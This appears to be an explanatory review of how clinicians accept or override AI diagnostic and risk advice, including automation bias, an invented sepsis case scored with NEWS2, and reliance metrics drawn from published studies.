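# How clinicians accept or override AI advice, and what changes when a cue signals that the AI may be wrong

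## How AI advice enters a clinical decision

Clinicians now make many decisions with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system processes a scan, a recording or a patient's record and displays its advice, which may be a prediction, a diagnosis or a recommendation. A doctor or nurse then makes the final decision. The clinician accepts the advice if the final decision matches it and overrides the advice if the decision differs. Accepting wrong advice or overriding correct advice can harm a patient. Researchers therefore want to know how well clinicians tell good advice from bad, and whether a warning that the AI may be wrong helps them. One such warning, a mismatch cue, appears when the AI's prediction conflicts with what an explicit clinical rule implies about the same patient.

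### What the clinician sees

The simplest advice is a label. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a program that marked each heart-sound recording as "normal" or "abnormal". Other systems produce a risk score or recommend a treatment. In its guidance on decision-support software, the US Food and Drug Administration (2026) describes programs that estimate the risk of death after a lung transplant and programs that recommend a particular antibiotic. Language models produce free text, such as a draft reply to a patient's message.

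When the AI gives a label, it is easy to tell whether the clinician accepted the advice. This is harder with a risk score, because a 12% chance of sepsis doesn't specify an action. Someone must first decide which score should lead to a blood test or to antibiotics. Acceptance is harder still to judge with drafted text. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as reviewers who accept, reject or revise the AI's output, but a doctor who revises one sentence of a draft may still send an error in the next.

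Accepting or overriding advice on screen can be a choice between two buttons. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated prescribing system that showed a warning after the user entered a prescription it treated as an error. The user could remove the medicine, or give a reason and prescribe it anyway. The warning linked to a standard drug reference, where the user could check whether the warning was right.

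In a real clinic, a clinician can also have reasons to accept AI advice that are unrelated to whether it is correct, because accepting and overriding have different consequences. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons for not taking a biopsy and reassuring the patient, and if the tool is right, the doctor may be liable for a delayed diagnosis.

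### Learned models and clinical rules

Most of these AI systems are models that developers fit to the records of past patients. The fitting process determines how the inputs combine into a prediction, so the developers do not write down the criteria for a diagnosis. Such a model can be accurate on average, yet nobody can list in advance the patients for whom it will fail. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) point out in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that a usually reliable model may confidently predict a low risk of cancer for a patient unlike those in its training data, with no sign that anything is wrong.

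The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, shows how much performance can depend on where and how it is measured. The model estimates which hospital patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that the second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the institution. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the same version across 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used only the highest prediction before the onset of sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction made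 during a stay. Only 14.5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, and only 4% of its individual positive predictions were right, so clinicians who work with it will see many false alerts.

A clinical rule works from criteria that anyone can read. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), is the standard way to detect deteriorating adult patients in the English health service. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) lists its inputs as breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each measurement scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. The nurse adds up the points, plus 2 if the patient needs extra oxygen. NICE's guideline for England, *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), uses the total to grade the risk of severe illness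 or death from sepsis in patients with a suspected infection: 7 or more indicates high risk, 5 or 6 moderate, 1 to 4 low and 0 very low.

Such criteria provide rule-based evidence about a patient, which can also be wrong. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes that NEWS2 does not include age, frailty or laboratory results and produces many false positives. The difference from AI advice is that people can work out many of a rule's failures beforehand. The Royal College warns that the score may be unreliable after a spinal cord injury, which can itself disturb pulse, temperature and blood pressure. It also advises against using the score in pregnancy or in children under 16. The College and NICE tell clinicians to combine the score with their own judgement.

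### Advice first or judgement first

Hospitals can bring AI advice into a decision at two points. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the advice from the start. In an AI-second workflow, the clinician records a judgement, then sees the advice, and may change that judgement.

Schlicker and colleagues set up both an AI-first and an AI-second workflow. All participants were first told the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording was made. The AI-first group then saw the program's label, played the heart sound as often as they liked, and gave a classification and a confidence rating. The AI-second group played the sound and gave a classification and a confidence rating before seeing the label. They could then replay the recording and revise both answers. Their initial classification was an unaided judgement, meaning a decision a clinician makes without seeing AI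 advice. The AI-first workflow doesn't record this judgement, so it is harder to know whether a clinician who agreed with the AI followed its advice or reached the same view independently.

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* gives reasons for asking clinicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. Clinicians who have already committed to an answer notice at once when the AI contradicts it. Those who see the advice early may never fully form their own opinion, and may stop looking for contrary evidence if the prediction seems reasonable. However, recording two decisions takes time, and clinicians who have made up their minds may reject good advice too readily. The benefit is also uncertain, because the initial judgement did not improve overall performance in the heart-sound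 experiment.

Alerts do not fit neatly into either workflow, because a sepsis warning may reach a doctor who has already examined the patient and formed a view, or one who has not thought about that patient for hours.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision support. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice when one's own judgement or the available evidence should have led to another decision.

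The bias takes two forms: errors of commission, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no alert came.

In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, incorrect alerts led medical students both to miss unsafe medicines and to withhold safe ones. The 120 students, all in their final two years, prescribed for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe. In some scenarios, the system gave no warning about the unsafe medicine and warned about a safe one. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 78% of these scenarios, compared with 49% when they had no alerts. They withheld the safe medicine in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. The design clearly separates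 the two errors, but the percentages may not hold for experienced prescribers because the participants were students and the alerts were simulated.

Omission is easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. Health Education England gives the example of software that flags urgent X-rays so that radiologists read them sooner. A radiologist still reads every image, but under pressure may come to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk. A good track record can make this worse. AHRQ notes that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, which makes them less likely to catch its few errors.

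Clinicians also err by relying on AI too little. Some distrust it despite strong evidence that it performs well, and many learn to ignore a system that has raised too many false alarms.

### The clinician as safeguard

Regulators rely on clinicians to catch AI errors, and in the United States this reliance affects which products the FDA oversees. The law that the FDA's guidance interprets excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

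In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. It also requires that the system be provided to them in a way that lets them stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act's high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned. The World Health Organization also recommends clinician review, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues.

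This makes sense because a regulator can test a product before it goes on sale, and a hospital can check that it works on local patients, but neither is present when the system makes a prediction about a particular person. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Price (2026) describes the provider as the one who presumably knows both the patient and the setting, but argues that providers are poorly prepared for the task.

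Lack of time is a large part of the problem. The FDA states in its guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. For that reason, the FDA does not accept clinician review as a substitute for its own oversight when a decision is time-critical, and it treats software that raises a sepsis alarm as a device. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that human oversight of medical AI is more symbolic than substantive because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning its output. According to a commentary summarised by Duke Health, for oversight to work, a clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

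Some evidence supports the critics. In the heart-sound experiment, the program's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero over 40 recordings. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and real malfunctions may be subtler or more erratic than this one. Still, the participants caught some of the errors. In the last block, where every label was wrong, they classified 58% of the recordings correctly, so they overrode the program more often than they followed it, even though most of them did not realise it had failed.

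The critics disagree about the remedy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, and wants regulators eventually to evaluate AI systems that can work without constant supervision. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone outperforms people using the same AI on some complex reasoning tasks. This suggests that human review can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones, although the article acknowledges that such tasks do not capture all of clinical practice. Schlicker and colleagues would keep clinicians involved and have the system provide cues that make its errors easier to spot.

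### A patient on whom model and rule disagree

Suppose a 68-year-old woman is on a general ward with a suspected chest infection. A nurse takes her observations and calculates her NEWS2 score. The patient and the AI model in this example are invented, but NEWS2 is a real scoring rule.

| Measurement | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
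| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 mmHg | 2 |
| Pulse | 112 per minute | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.8 °C | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A score of 7 puts her in the high-risk group, for whom NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* recommends broad-spectrum intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The hospital also runs a machine-learning model for sepsis, which combines the same observations with her age, blood results and past diagnoses. The model's result on the screen is "low risk of sepsis".

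If the doctor overrides the model, the patient gets antibiotics within the hour. If the doctor accepts its prediction and treats her as low-risk, NICE's pathway allows the team to consider delaying antibiotics for up to six hours while they look for a more specific diagnosis. The delay could be dangerous if she has sepsis. If she is only dehydrated, which can also raise the pulse and lower blood pressure, it might spare her unnecessary antibiotics.

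The doctor cannot tell from the two results which is right. The patient's normal blood results, which NEWS2 ignores, may have lowered the model's estimate for good reason, or the model may have learned from patients unlike her. The doctor can check the seven NEWS2 points by hand but cannot check the model's prediction this way. A mismatch cue would point out the conflict and leave the doctor to resolve it. For example, it might display a message that NEWS2 indicates high risk while the model predicts low risk.

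The display also affects which kind of error the doctor might make. If the patient has sepsis and the doctor delays treatment because the screen shows "low risk", that is an error of commission, since the doctor followed wrong advice. If the model only ever raises alarms and raised none this time, the same delay is an error of omission. Conversely, the model might raise an alarm when the NEWS2 score is only 2, and accepting the advice could then mean giving strong antibiotics to someone without sepsis.

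## Telling overreliance apart from justified acceptance

Suppose the 68-year-old woman in the example does have sepsis, and her doctor delays antibiotics after the model displays "low risk". The doctor has accepted wrong advice, but that alone does not establish overreliance, because the same decision can have different causes. The advice caused the delay if the doctor was about to treat her and held back because of the model. But if the doctor had already attributed her symptoms to dehydration, the delay would have happened anyway, through an error of clinical judgement.

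### Four outcomes

Even with only final decisions, a researcher can count how often clinicians accept or override advice when it is correct and when it is wrong. The counts below come from an invented set of 100 patients, each of whom either has a disease or does not.

| | Advice correct (80 patients) | Advice wrong (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician accepts** | 68 | 12 |
| **Clinician overrides** | 12 (harmful overrides) | 8 (corrective overrides) |

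Three rates summarise the table:

- The AI correctness rate, p, is 80/100 = 0.80.
- Acceptance of correct advice, a, is 68/80 = 0.85.
- Override of wrong advice, o, is 8/20 = 0.40.

Overall appropriate reliance is the share of all cases in which the clinician accepted correct advice or overrode wrong advice. It equals p·a + (1 − p)·o, which here is 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76.

When there are only two possible answers, this figure equals the clinician's final accuracy, because anyone who rejects a wrong "disease" is left with a correct "no disease". With more options, the two figures can differ. If the AI suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient who has a blood clot in the lung, a doctor who overrides it and diagnoses heart failure has rejected wrong advice but is still wrong. If a share s of corrective overrides reach the right answer, accuracy is p·a + (1 − p)·o·s. With s at 0.75, the clinician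 in the example would be right about 74 patients, while appropriate reliance would stay at 0.76.

The overall figure can also be misleading. A clinician who accepted everything the AI displayed would have a = 1 and o = 0 and score 0.80, higher than 0.76. A study should therefore report a and o separately, along with p.

### What the clinician thought first

In an AI-second workflow, researchers can also record whether the clinician's first judgement was right. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns.

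Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave names to three patterns that end in error, building on an earlier two-by-two scheme by Jussupow and colleagues. In a true conflict error, the AI is right and the clinician keeps a wrong answer. In a false conflict error, the clinician starts out right and switches to wrong advice. In a false confirmation error, clinician and AI are both wrong, and the clinician sees no reason to reconsider. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, added the true confirmation error, in which clinician and AI are both right and the clinician then changes to a wrong answer. They also named the four patterns that end well. The same 100 invented patients divide up like this:

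| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Patients | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Right | 59 | Correct true confirmation |
| Right | Correct | Wrong | 1 | True confirmation error |
| Wrong | Correct | Right | 9 | Correct true conflict |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 11 | True conflict error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Correct false conflict |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | False conflict error |
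| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Correct false confirmation |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | False confirmation error |

The clinician accepted wrong advice for 12 patients, but had already made the same mistake for 9 of them. The clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one for only the other 3. Wies and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from 109 clinicians who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The clinicians agreed with wrong advice 195 times, and in 131 of those cases they had also given the wrong diagnosis without the AI.

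Researchers don't agree on what to call these shared mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three conventions. Ten experiments used the "traditional" view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Ten excluded cases where the person's first judgement and the advice agree. The other two called a shared mistake "detrimental reliance". In the invented set, the rate of overreliance is 12 out of 20 under the traditional view and 3 out of 10 when only disagreements count. Published rates are hard to compare unless the reader knows which convention the researchers used. The conventions have also had little testing on professionals, because 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people.

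A mistake that the clinician and the AI share can still do harm. *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024), by Rosenbacke and three colleagues, addresses a dispute about whether an AI can replace a second doctor. Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI's opinion unless it differs greatly from the physician's, whereas Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion in any case. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the answer depends on how often the AI endorses a wrong decision, an error that is very hard to detect. In the invented set of 100 patients, the clinician and the AI initially agree on 70 and are both wrong on 10 of those. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only 6 (0.30 × 0.20 × 100). Errors overlap like this when the same patients are difficult for both.

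When the AI agrees with a doctor's first judgement, the doctor may also stop looking for other explanations too early. For example, a doctor whose first guess was dehydration might skip the NEWS2 chart, which they would otherwise have checked, because the model displayed "low risk". This is automation bias even though the doctor's answer never changed. Recording the doctor's first judgement won't reveal it, but including a comparison group that works without the AI can.

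Comparison groups also help when clinicians see the advice from the start. For such studies, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used the share of unaided participants who disagreed with the AI on a case to estimate how many people could have changed their minds. They used the difference between the aided and unaided groups to estimate how many did. Together, these estimates give the average reliance for each case, but they can't identify which individuals the advice swayed.

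Even when a clinician's first judgement is recorded, a different final answer doesn't prove that the AI changed their mind, because people who read the same image twice don't always give the same answer. The clinicians in the melanoma study gave their unaided diagnoses at least two weeks before they saw the AI's. In 58 of 1,508 decisions, they went from a right answer to a wrong one although the AI was right. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations from the AI may have put them off its advice. But some of these changes may be chance, and so may some apparent switches towards the AI.

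### Rates of switching

When the clinician and the AI already agree, the clinician doesn't have to choose between them, so many researchers measure reliance only in cases where the two disagree. They disagreed about 30 of the 100 patients. The AI was right about 20 of these and the clinician about the other 10.

- Switching to correct advice: 9/20 = 0.45. Researchers call this relative AI reliance.
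- Switching to wrong advice: 3/10 = 0.30. The remainder, 0.70, is relative self-reliance.
- Switching overall: 12/30 = 0.40. This is the switch fraction.

The switch fraction measures how often people follow advice but not whether they follow it at the right times. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this distinction and notes that researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately. For numerical advice, such as a risk score, they can use the weight of advice, which is the change in the clinician's estimate divided by the gap between the initial estimate and the AI's figure. A doctor who first estimates a 10% risk of sepsis, sees the AI's figure of 30% and settles on 15% has a weight of advice of 5/20, or 0.25.

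Acceptance rates alone don't show whether a clinician can tell correct AI advice from wrong advice. The clinician in the example accepted 85% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. But the clinician's first judgements had already matched 75% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. The same 25-point gap existed before the clinician saw the advice, so it came from the clinician's own diagnostic skill.

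### Telling good advice from bad, or just being more willing

Two clinicians' switching rates can differ because one is better at spotting bad advice or because one is more reluctant to take any advice. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates this ability from this reluctance.

Imagine that each piece of advice that contradicts the clinician strikes him or her as more or less plausible. Correct advice tends to seem more plausible than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The clinician switches whenever plausibility passes some threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of correct and of wrong advice. Response bias, written c, describes where the threshold lies. A positive c means the clinician tends to reject advice and a negative c means the clinician tends to accept it. Berger and colleagues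 calculate them from the rate of switching to correct advice, H, and the rate of switching to wrong advice, F:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. For the invented clinician, z(0.45) is −0.126 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is 0.40 and c is 0.33. This clinician is poor at telling good advice from bad and somewhat reluctant to accept either.

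Suppose a training course makes the clinician more willing to accept advice, lowering c to zero while d′ stays at 0.40. The clinician would switch to correct advice 58% of the time instead of 45%, but would also switch to wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 30%. The number of patients judged correctly would rise from 76 to about 77, and only because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. If something instead raised discrimination (d′) to 1.0 and left c at its original value, the clinician would switch to correct advice 57% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, and the number of patients judged correctly would rise to about 79.

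If a failure-detection cue only makes clinicians warier, they will reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, and c will rise. A useful cue helps them tell correct advice from wrong advice, which raises d′. If a trial reports only that clinicians accepted less wrong advice, readers can't tell which effect the cue had.

Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten datasets, four of them medical. When people initially disagreed with the AI's advice, they switched to it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were therefore both poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and reluctant to switch. Whether that reluctance is a fault depends on who is more accurate, because a clinician who is more accurate than the AI should be hard to persuade.

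The calculation assumes that plausibility varies as much among correct advice as among wrong advice. The result is also unstable when there are few cases. The invented clinician disagreed with the AI in only ten cases where the AI was wrong, and switching to the AI's answer in one more of them would cut d′ from 0.40 to 0.13.

### Advice that was worth accepting at the time

All of these measures use the truth about the patient, which the clinician did not have. If an AI is right about nine in ten patients of a certain kind, and the clinician's own opinion is little better than a guess, accepting the AI's advice is sensible for all of these patients, including those it gets wrong.

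Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. For the invented clinician, this is 0.40. They compare it with the level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right. Someone who follows the AI more often than this decision-maker would is overrelying, and someone who follows it less often is underrelying.

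Suppose the 30 disagreements involve 18 patients with clear scans and 12 with blurred ones. The AI is right about 15 of the 18 clear scans, and the clinician is right about 7 of the 12 blurred ones. A rational clinician would follow the AI on every clear scan and their own judgement on every blurred one. That gives 22 right answers, plus the 60 cases where both were already right, for a total of 82. The rational reliance level is therefore 18/30, or 0.60. The real clinician's level is 0.40, which is underreliance, even though they accepted wrong advice 12 times.

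Guo and colleagues then split the 6-patient shortfall between 82 and 76 into two losses. A rational clinician who could follow the AI only 12 times would do so only on clear scans, and could expect to be right about 78 patients in total. The reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely, is therefore 4 patients. The discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong patients, is the other 2. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining clinician and AI could add, which here is 2 patients because the AI alone would get 80 right and the best combination 82. This gives a reliance loss of 2.0 and a discrimination loss of 1.0.

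The usual way of counting gives contradictory results. Half of the clinician's 24 final errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests overreliance. But the clinician's final judgements were more accurate than the first ones (70 right) and less accurate than the AI's (80 right), which suggests too little reliance. The comparison with a rational decision-maker resolves the contradiction by supporting the conclusion that the clinician relied on the AI too little.

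The method depends on knowing the odds that the AI is right. A researcher who designs an experiment can work these out, but a doctor on a ward rarely knows them for patients similar to the one being treated. The method is therefore better for analysing experiments than for judging an individual doctor.

### Measures of influence

A clinician can agree with an AI without taking any notice of it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) therefore set out to measure influence, which they define as the system's capacity to change a user's decision or confidence. Their main measures, applied to the invented patients, are as follows.

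| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Error rate in agreement | Wrong decisions that match the advice ÷ all that match | 12/80 = 0.15 |
| Dominance strength | Changed decisions ÷ all decisions | 14/100 = 0.14 |
| Dominance orientation | (Changes for the better − changes for the worse) ÷ all changes | (10 − 4)/14 = 0.43 |
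| Deference strength | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all decisions | 12/100 = 0.12 |
| AI decision impact | Odds of error unaided ÷ odds of error with AI | (30/70) ÷ (24/76) = 1.36 |
| Automation bias | Odds of switching to wrong advice ÷ odds of resisting it | (3/97) ÷ (7/93) = 0.41 |
| Self-anchoring bias | Odds of resisting correct advice ÷ odds of switching to it | (11/89) ÷ (9/91) = 1.25 |
| Influence index | Agreement with the AI after advice − agreement before, both corrected for chance | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |

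The influence index here is calculated with chance agreement set at 50%. For the two bias measures, a value of 1 means the clinician is as likely to make the error as to avoid it. The invented clinician is fairly resistant to wrong advice but a little too likely to keep their own wrong answers.

Campagner and colleagues' data show that agreement with an AI isn't enough to establish that it influenced a decision. In one study, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, and their final decisions matched the AI's 71% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays and matched it 72% of the time. The influence index was 0.27 for the orthopaedists but about zero for the radiologists, which means the advice had not moved the radiologists towards the AI's answers, even though they agreed with it about as often.

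The framework also has a version of appropriate reliance that includes confidence. It counts cases where the clinician ended up right after a wrong first judgement or wrong advice. It also counts cases where the clinician and AI were both right throughout and the clinician became more confident, and cases where both were wrong throughout and the clinician became less confident. Suppose the invented clinician became more confident about 30 of the 59 patients for whom both were right throughout, and less confident about 2 of the 9 for whom both were wrong throughout. The score would be (9 + 7 + 1 + 30 + 2)/100 = 0.49. Appropriate influence adjusts this score for chance, as 1 − (1 − 0.49)/(1 − E), where E is the score expected by chance. If E were 0.40, appropriate influence would be 0.15.

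This version is harder to interpret because a clinician who is already certain can't become more confident, and so gets no credit for rightly agreeing with the AI. The published scores are also inconsistent. For a study in which 21 clinicians read heart tracings, Campagner and colleagues give a score of 0.52, while *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) sets out the same formula but gives 0.17. The raw counts of the eight patterns are a safer basis for comparison than either score.

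An error count doesn't show how many chances clinicians had to make the error, though. An earlier article by Rosenbacke and colleagues argued that AI had helped the weakest clinicians in the melanoma study to "stamp out" true conflict errors. Wies and colleagues counted the chances and found 104 cases in which the AI was right and one of these clinicians was wrong. The clinicians kept their wrong answer in 52 of them, a rate of 50%, compared with 45% across all clinicians. The weakest group was slightly worse at taking correct advice. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of software for lung cancer, uses all eight patterns to analyse oncologists' decisions.

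### Decisions that don't fit the boxes

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to this whole approach, arguing that accept-or-reject measures suit only simple situations, in which the AI and the clinician perform exactly the same task. An intensive-care doctor may follow part of a treatment recommendation and ignore the rest, depending on how urgent the case is. An alert may also arrive after the doctor has already placed the order, which makes it useless however accurate it is. Clinicians also use AI in unplanned ways, such as to justify a decision to colleagues.

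Their objection to studies of wrong advice is more serious. Several experiments have found that incorrect AI diagnoses mislead clinicians, but participants can usually only give a diagnosis. On a real ward, a wrong diagnosis might lead a doctor to order another test or see the patient again soon, and either could reveal the error. An experiment without those options may exaggerate the harm.

This is a good reason to build more realistic experiments, as Sivaraman and colleagues recommend. For example, they would have radiologists write their findings as free text, as they do for real patients. It isn't a reason to stop counting how often doctors accept wrong advice, and Sivaraman and colleagues don't propose dropping reliance measures altogether. They accept that calibrating reliance is essential when an opaque or error-prone system performs critical tasks. A further test may catch a wrong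 diagnosis, but researchers need counts to know how often doctors order that test and how often they send the patient home.

Researchers can also count partial acceptance if they choose the right decision to record. A doctor who sees "low risk" beside a NEWS2 score of 7 might neither accept nor override the prediction, but send a blood sample and return in half an hour. A researcher could record whether the patient received antibiotics within the hour and whether she had sepsis. If she had sepsis and the antibiotics came late, the case counts as a possible harm of wrong advice, whatever the doctor thought of the model. To decide whether this was overreliance, the researcher would still need to know what the doctor would have done without the prediction.

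## How wrong advice changes decisions compared with unaided judgement

Researchers can't observe the same clinician judging a case for the first time both with and without AI advice. They have to estimate the decision they didn't see, usually from other clinicians, other cases or an earlier judgement by the same clinician. Without this estimate, agreement with an AI can look like deference to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it predicted none. Many of the scans without a clot would probably have looked clear to a radiologist working alone, so these figures don't measure how many decisions the software changed.

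### Where the unaided decision comes from

In the simplest comparison, researchers randomly assign some clinicians to work with the AI and others to work without it. No one sees a case twice, so memory can't affect the result, but because clinicians differ widely in skill, a small trial may miss a real effect. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use a language model with those who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, and their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Similar overall scores can also hide opposite effects, because the model may have helped physicians on some cases and misled them on others.

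In a crossover study, every clinician works both with and without the AI, so differences in skill between clinicians don't distort the comparison. If clinicians see the same cases twice, researchers leave a gap of some weeks, called a washout, so that memories of the cases fade. They also have half the participants start with the AI, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of the advice. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a study without these precautions, in which 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then diagnosed them again on the same day with a language model's help. Any improvement could partly come from trying the same cases a second time.

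In an AI-second workflow, clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice, which gives a direct record of their unaided decision. But they may then defend that decision, so the workflow may understate how much the same advice would sway someone who saw it from the start.

With any of these designs, researchers need to analyse the cases the AI got wrong separately to measure the harm of wrong advice. If they use separate groups or separate cases, they also need to know what the AI would have advised on the cases clinicians judged without it.

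### Wrong suggestions in a simulated clinic

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by a language model. The cases came from a pool of 40 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In every consultation, an AI assistant updated a list of possible diagnoses during the conversation, but the researchers randomized, for each case, whether the doctor could see it. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other family doctors judged them without knowing which consultations had been assisted.

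The safety analysis compared the doctor's first diagnosis with the diagnoses that the assistant rated as highly likely.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All consultations | 140 | 120 |
| AI suggestion wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
| Remaining consultations | 89 | 73 |
| Doctor's diagnosis matched a correct suggestion | 73 (82%) | 47 (64%) |

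When the AI's visible suggestions were wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who couldn't see the suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time. Doctor and AI were working from the same conversation, and a patient whose symptoms point to the wrong disease can mislead both. At the unassisted rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened anyway, which leaves about 8 that the visible suggestions might explain.

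Even those 8 are uncertain. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the rates of matching errors were 55.8% and 38.8%. The gap of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09). Wrong suggestions could have no effect, or they could roughly double the rate of matching errors. The study therefore also doesn't show that doctors safely ignored the wrong suggestions.

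Seeing a correct suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 16 for a wrong one. On these raw figures, the doctors became more willing to agree with the AI without becoming noticeably better at choosing when to agree. This still helped on average, because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones, a significant difference. Their first diagnosis was correct in 56% of assisted consultations and 51% of unassisted ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

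Even with randomisation, the 51 and 47 consultations with wrong suggestions may differ in more than whether the doctor could see the suggestion. The AI's suggestions depended on what the doctor asked, and doctors who could see the display also saw its prompts for further questions. Doctors in both conditions had no access to guidelines, the internet or colleagues, so they couldn't check a suspicious diagnosis as they might in a real clinic. One of the affiliations listed in the paper is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

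### Pathologists and the ten-second clock

A doctor's final answer can move towards the AI's without matching it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this partial movement by asking 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate before they test a tumour's DNA. One common method requires at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer may give a false negative.

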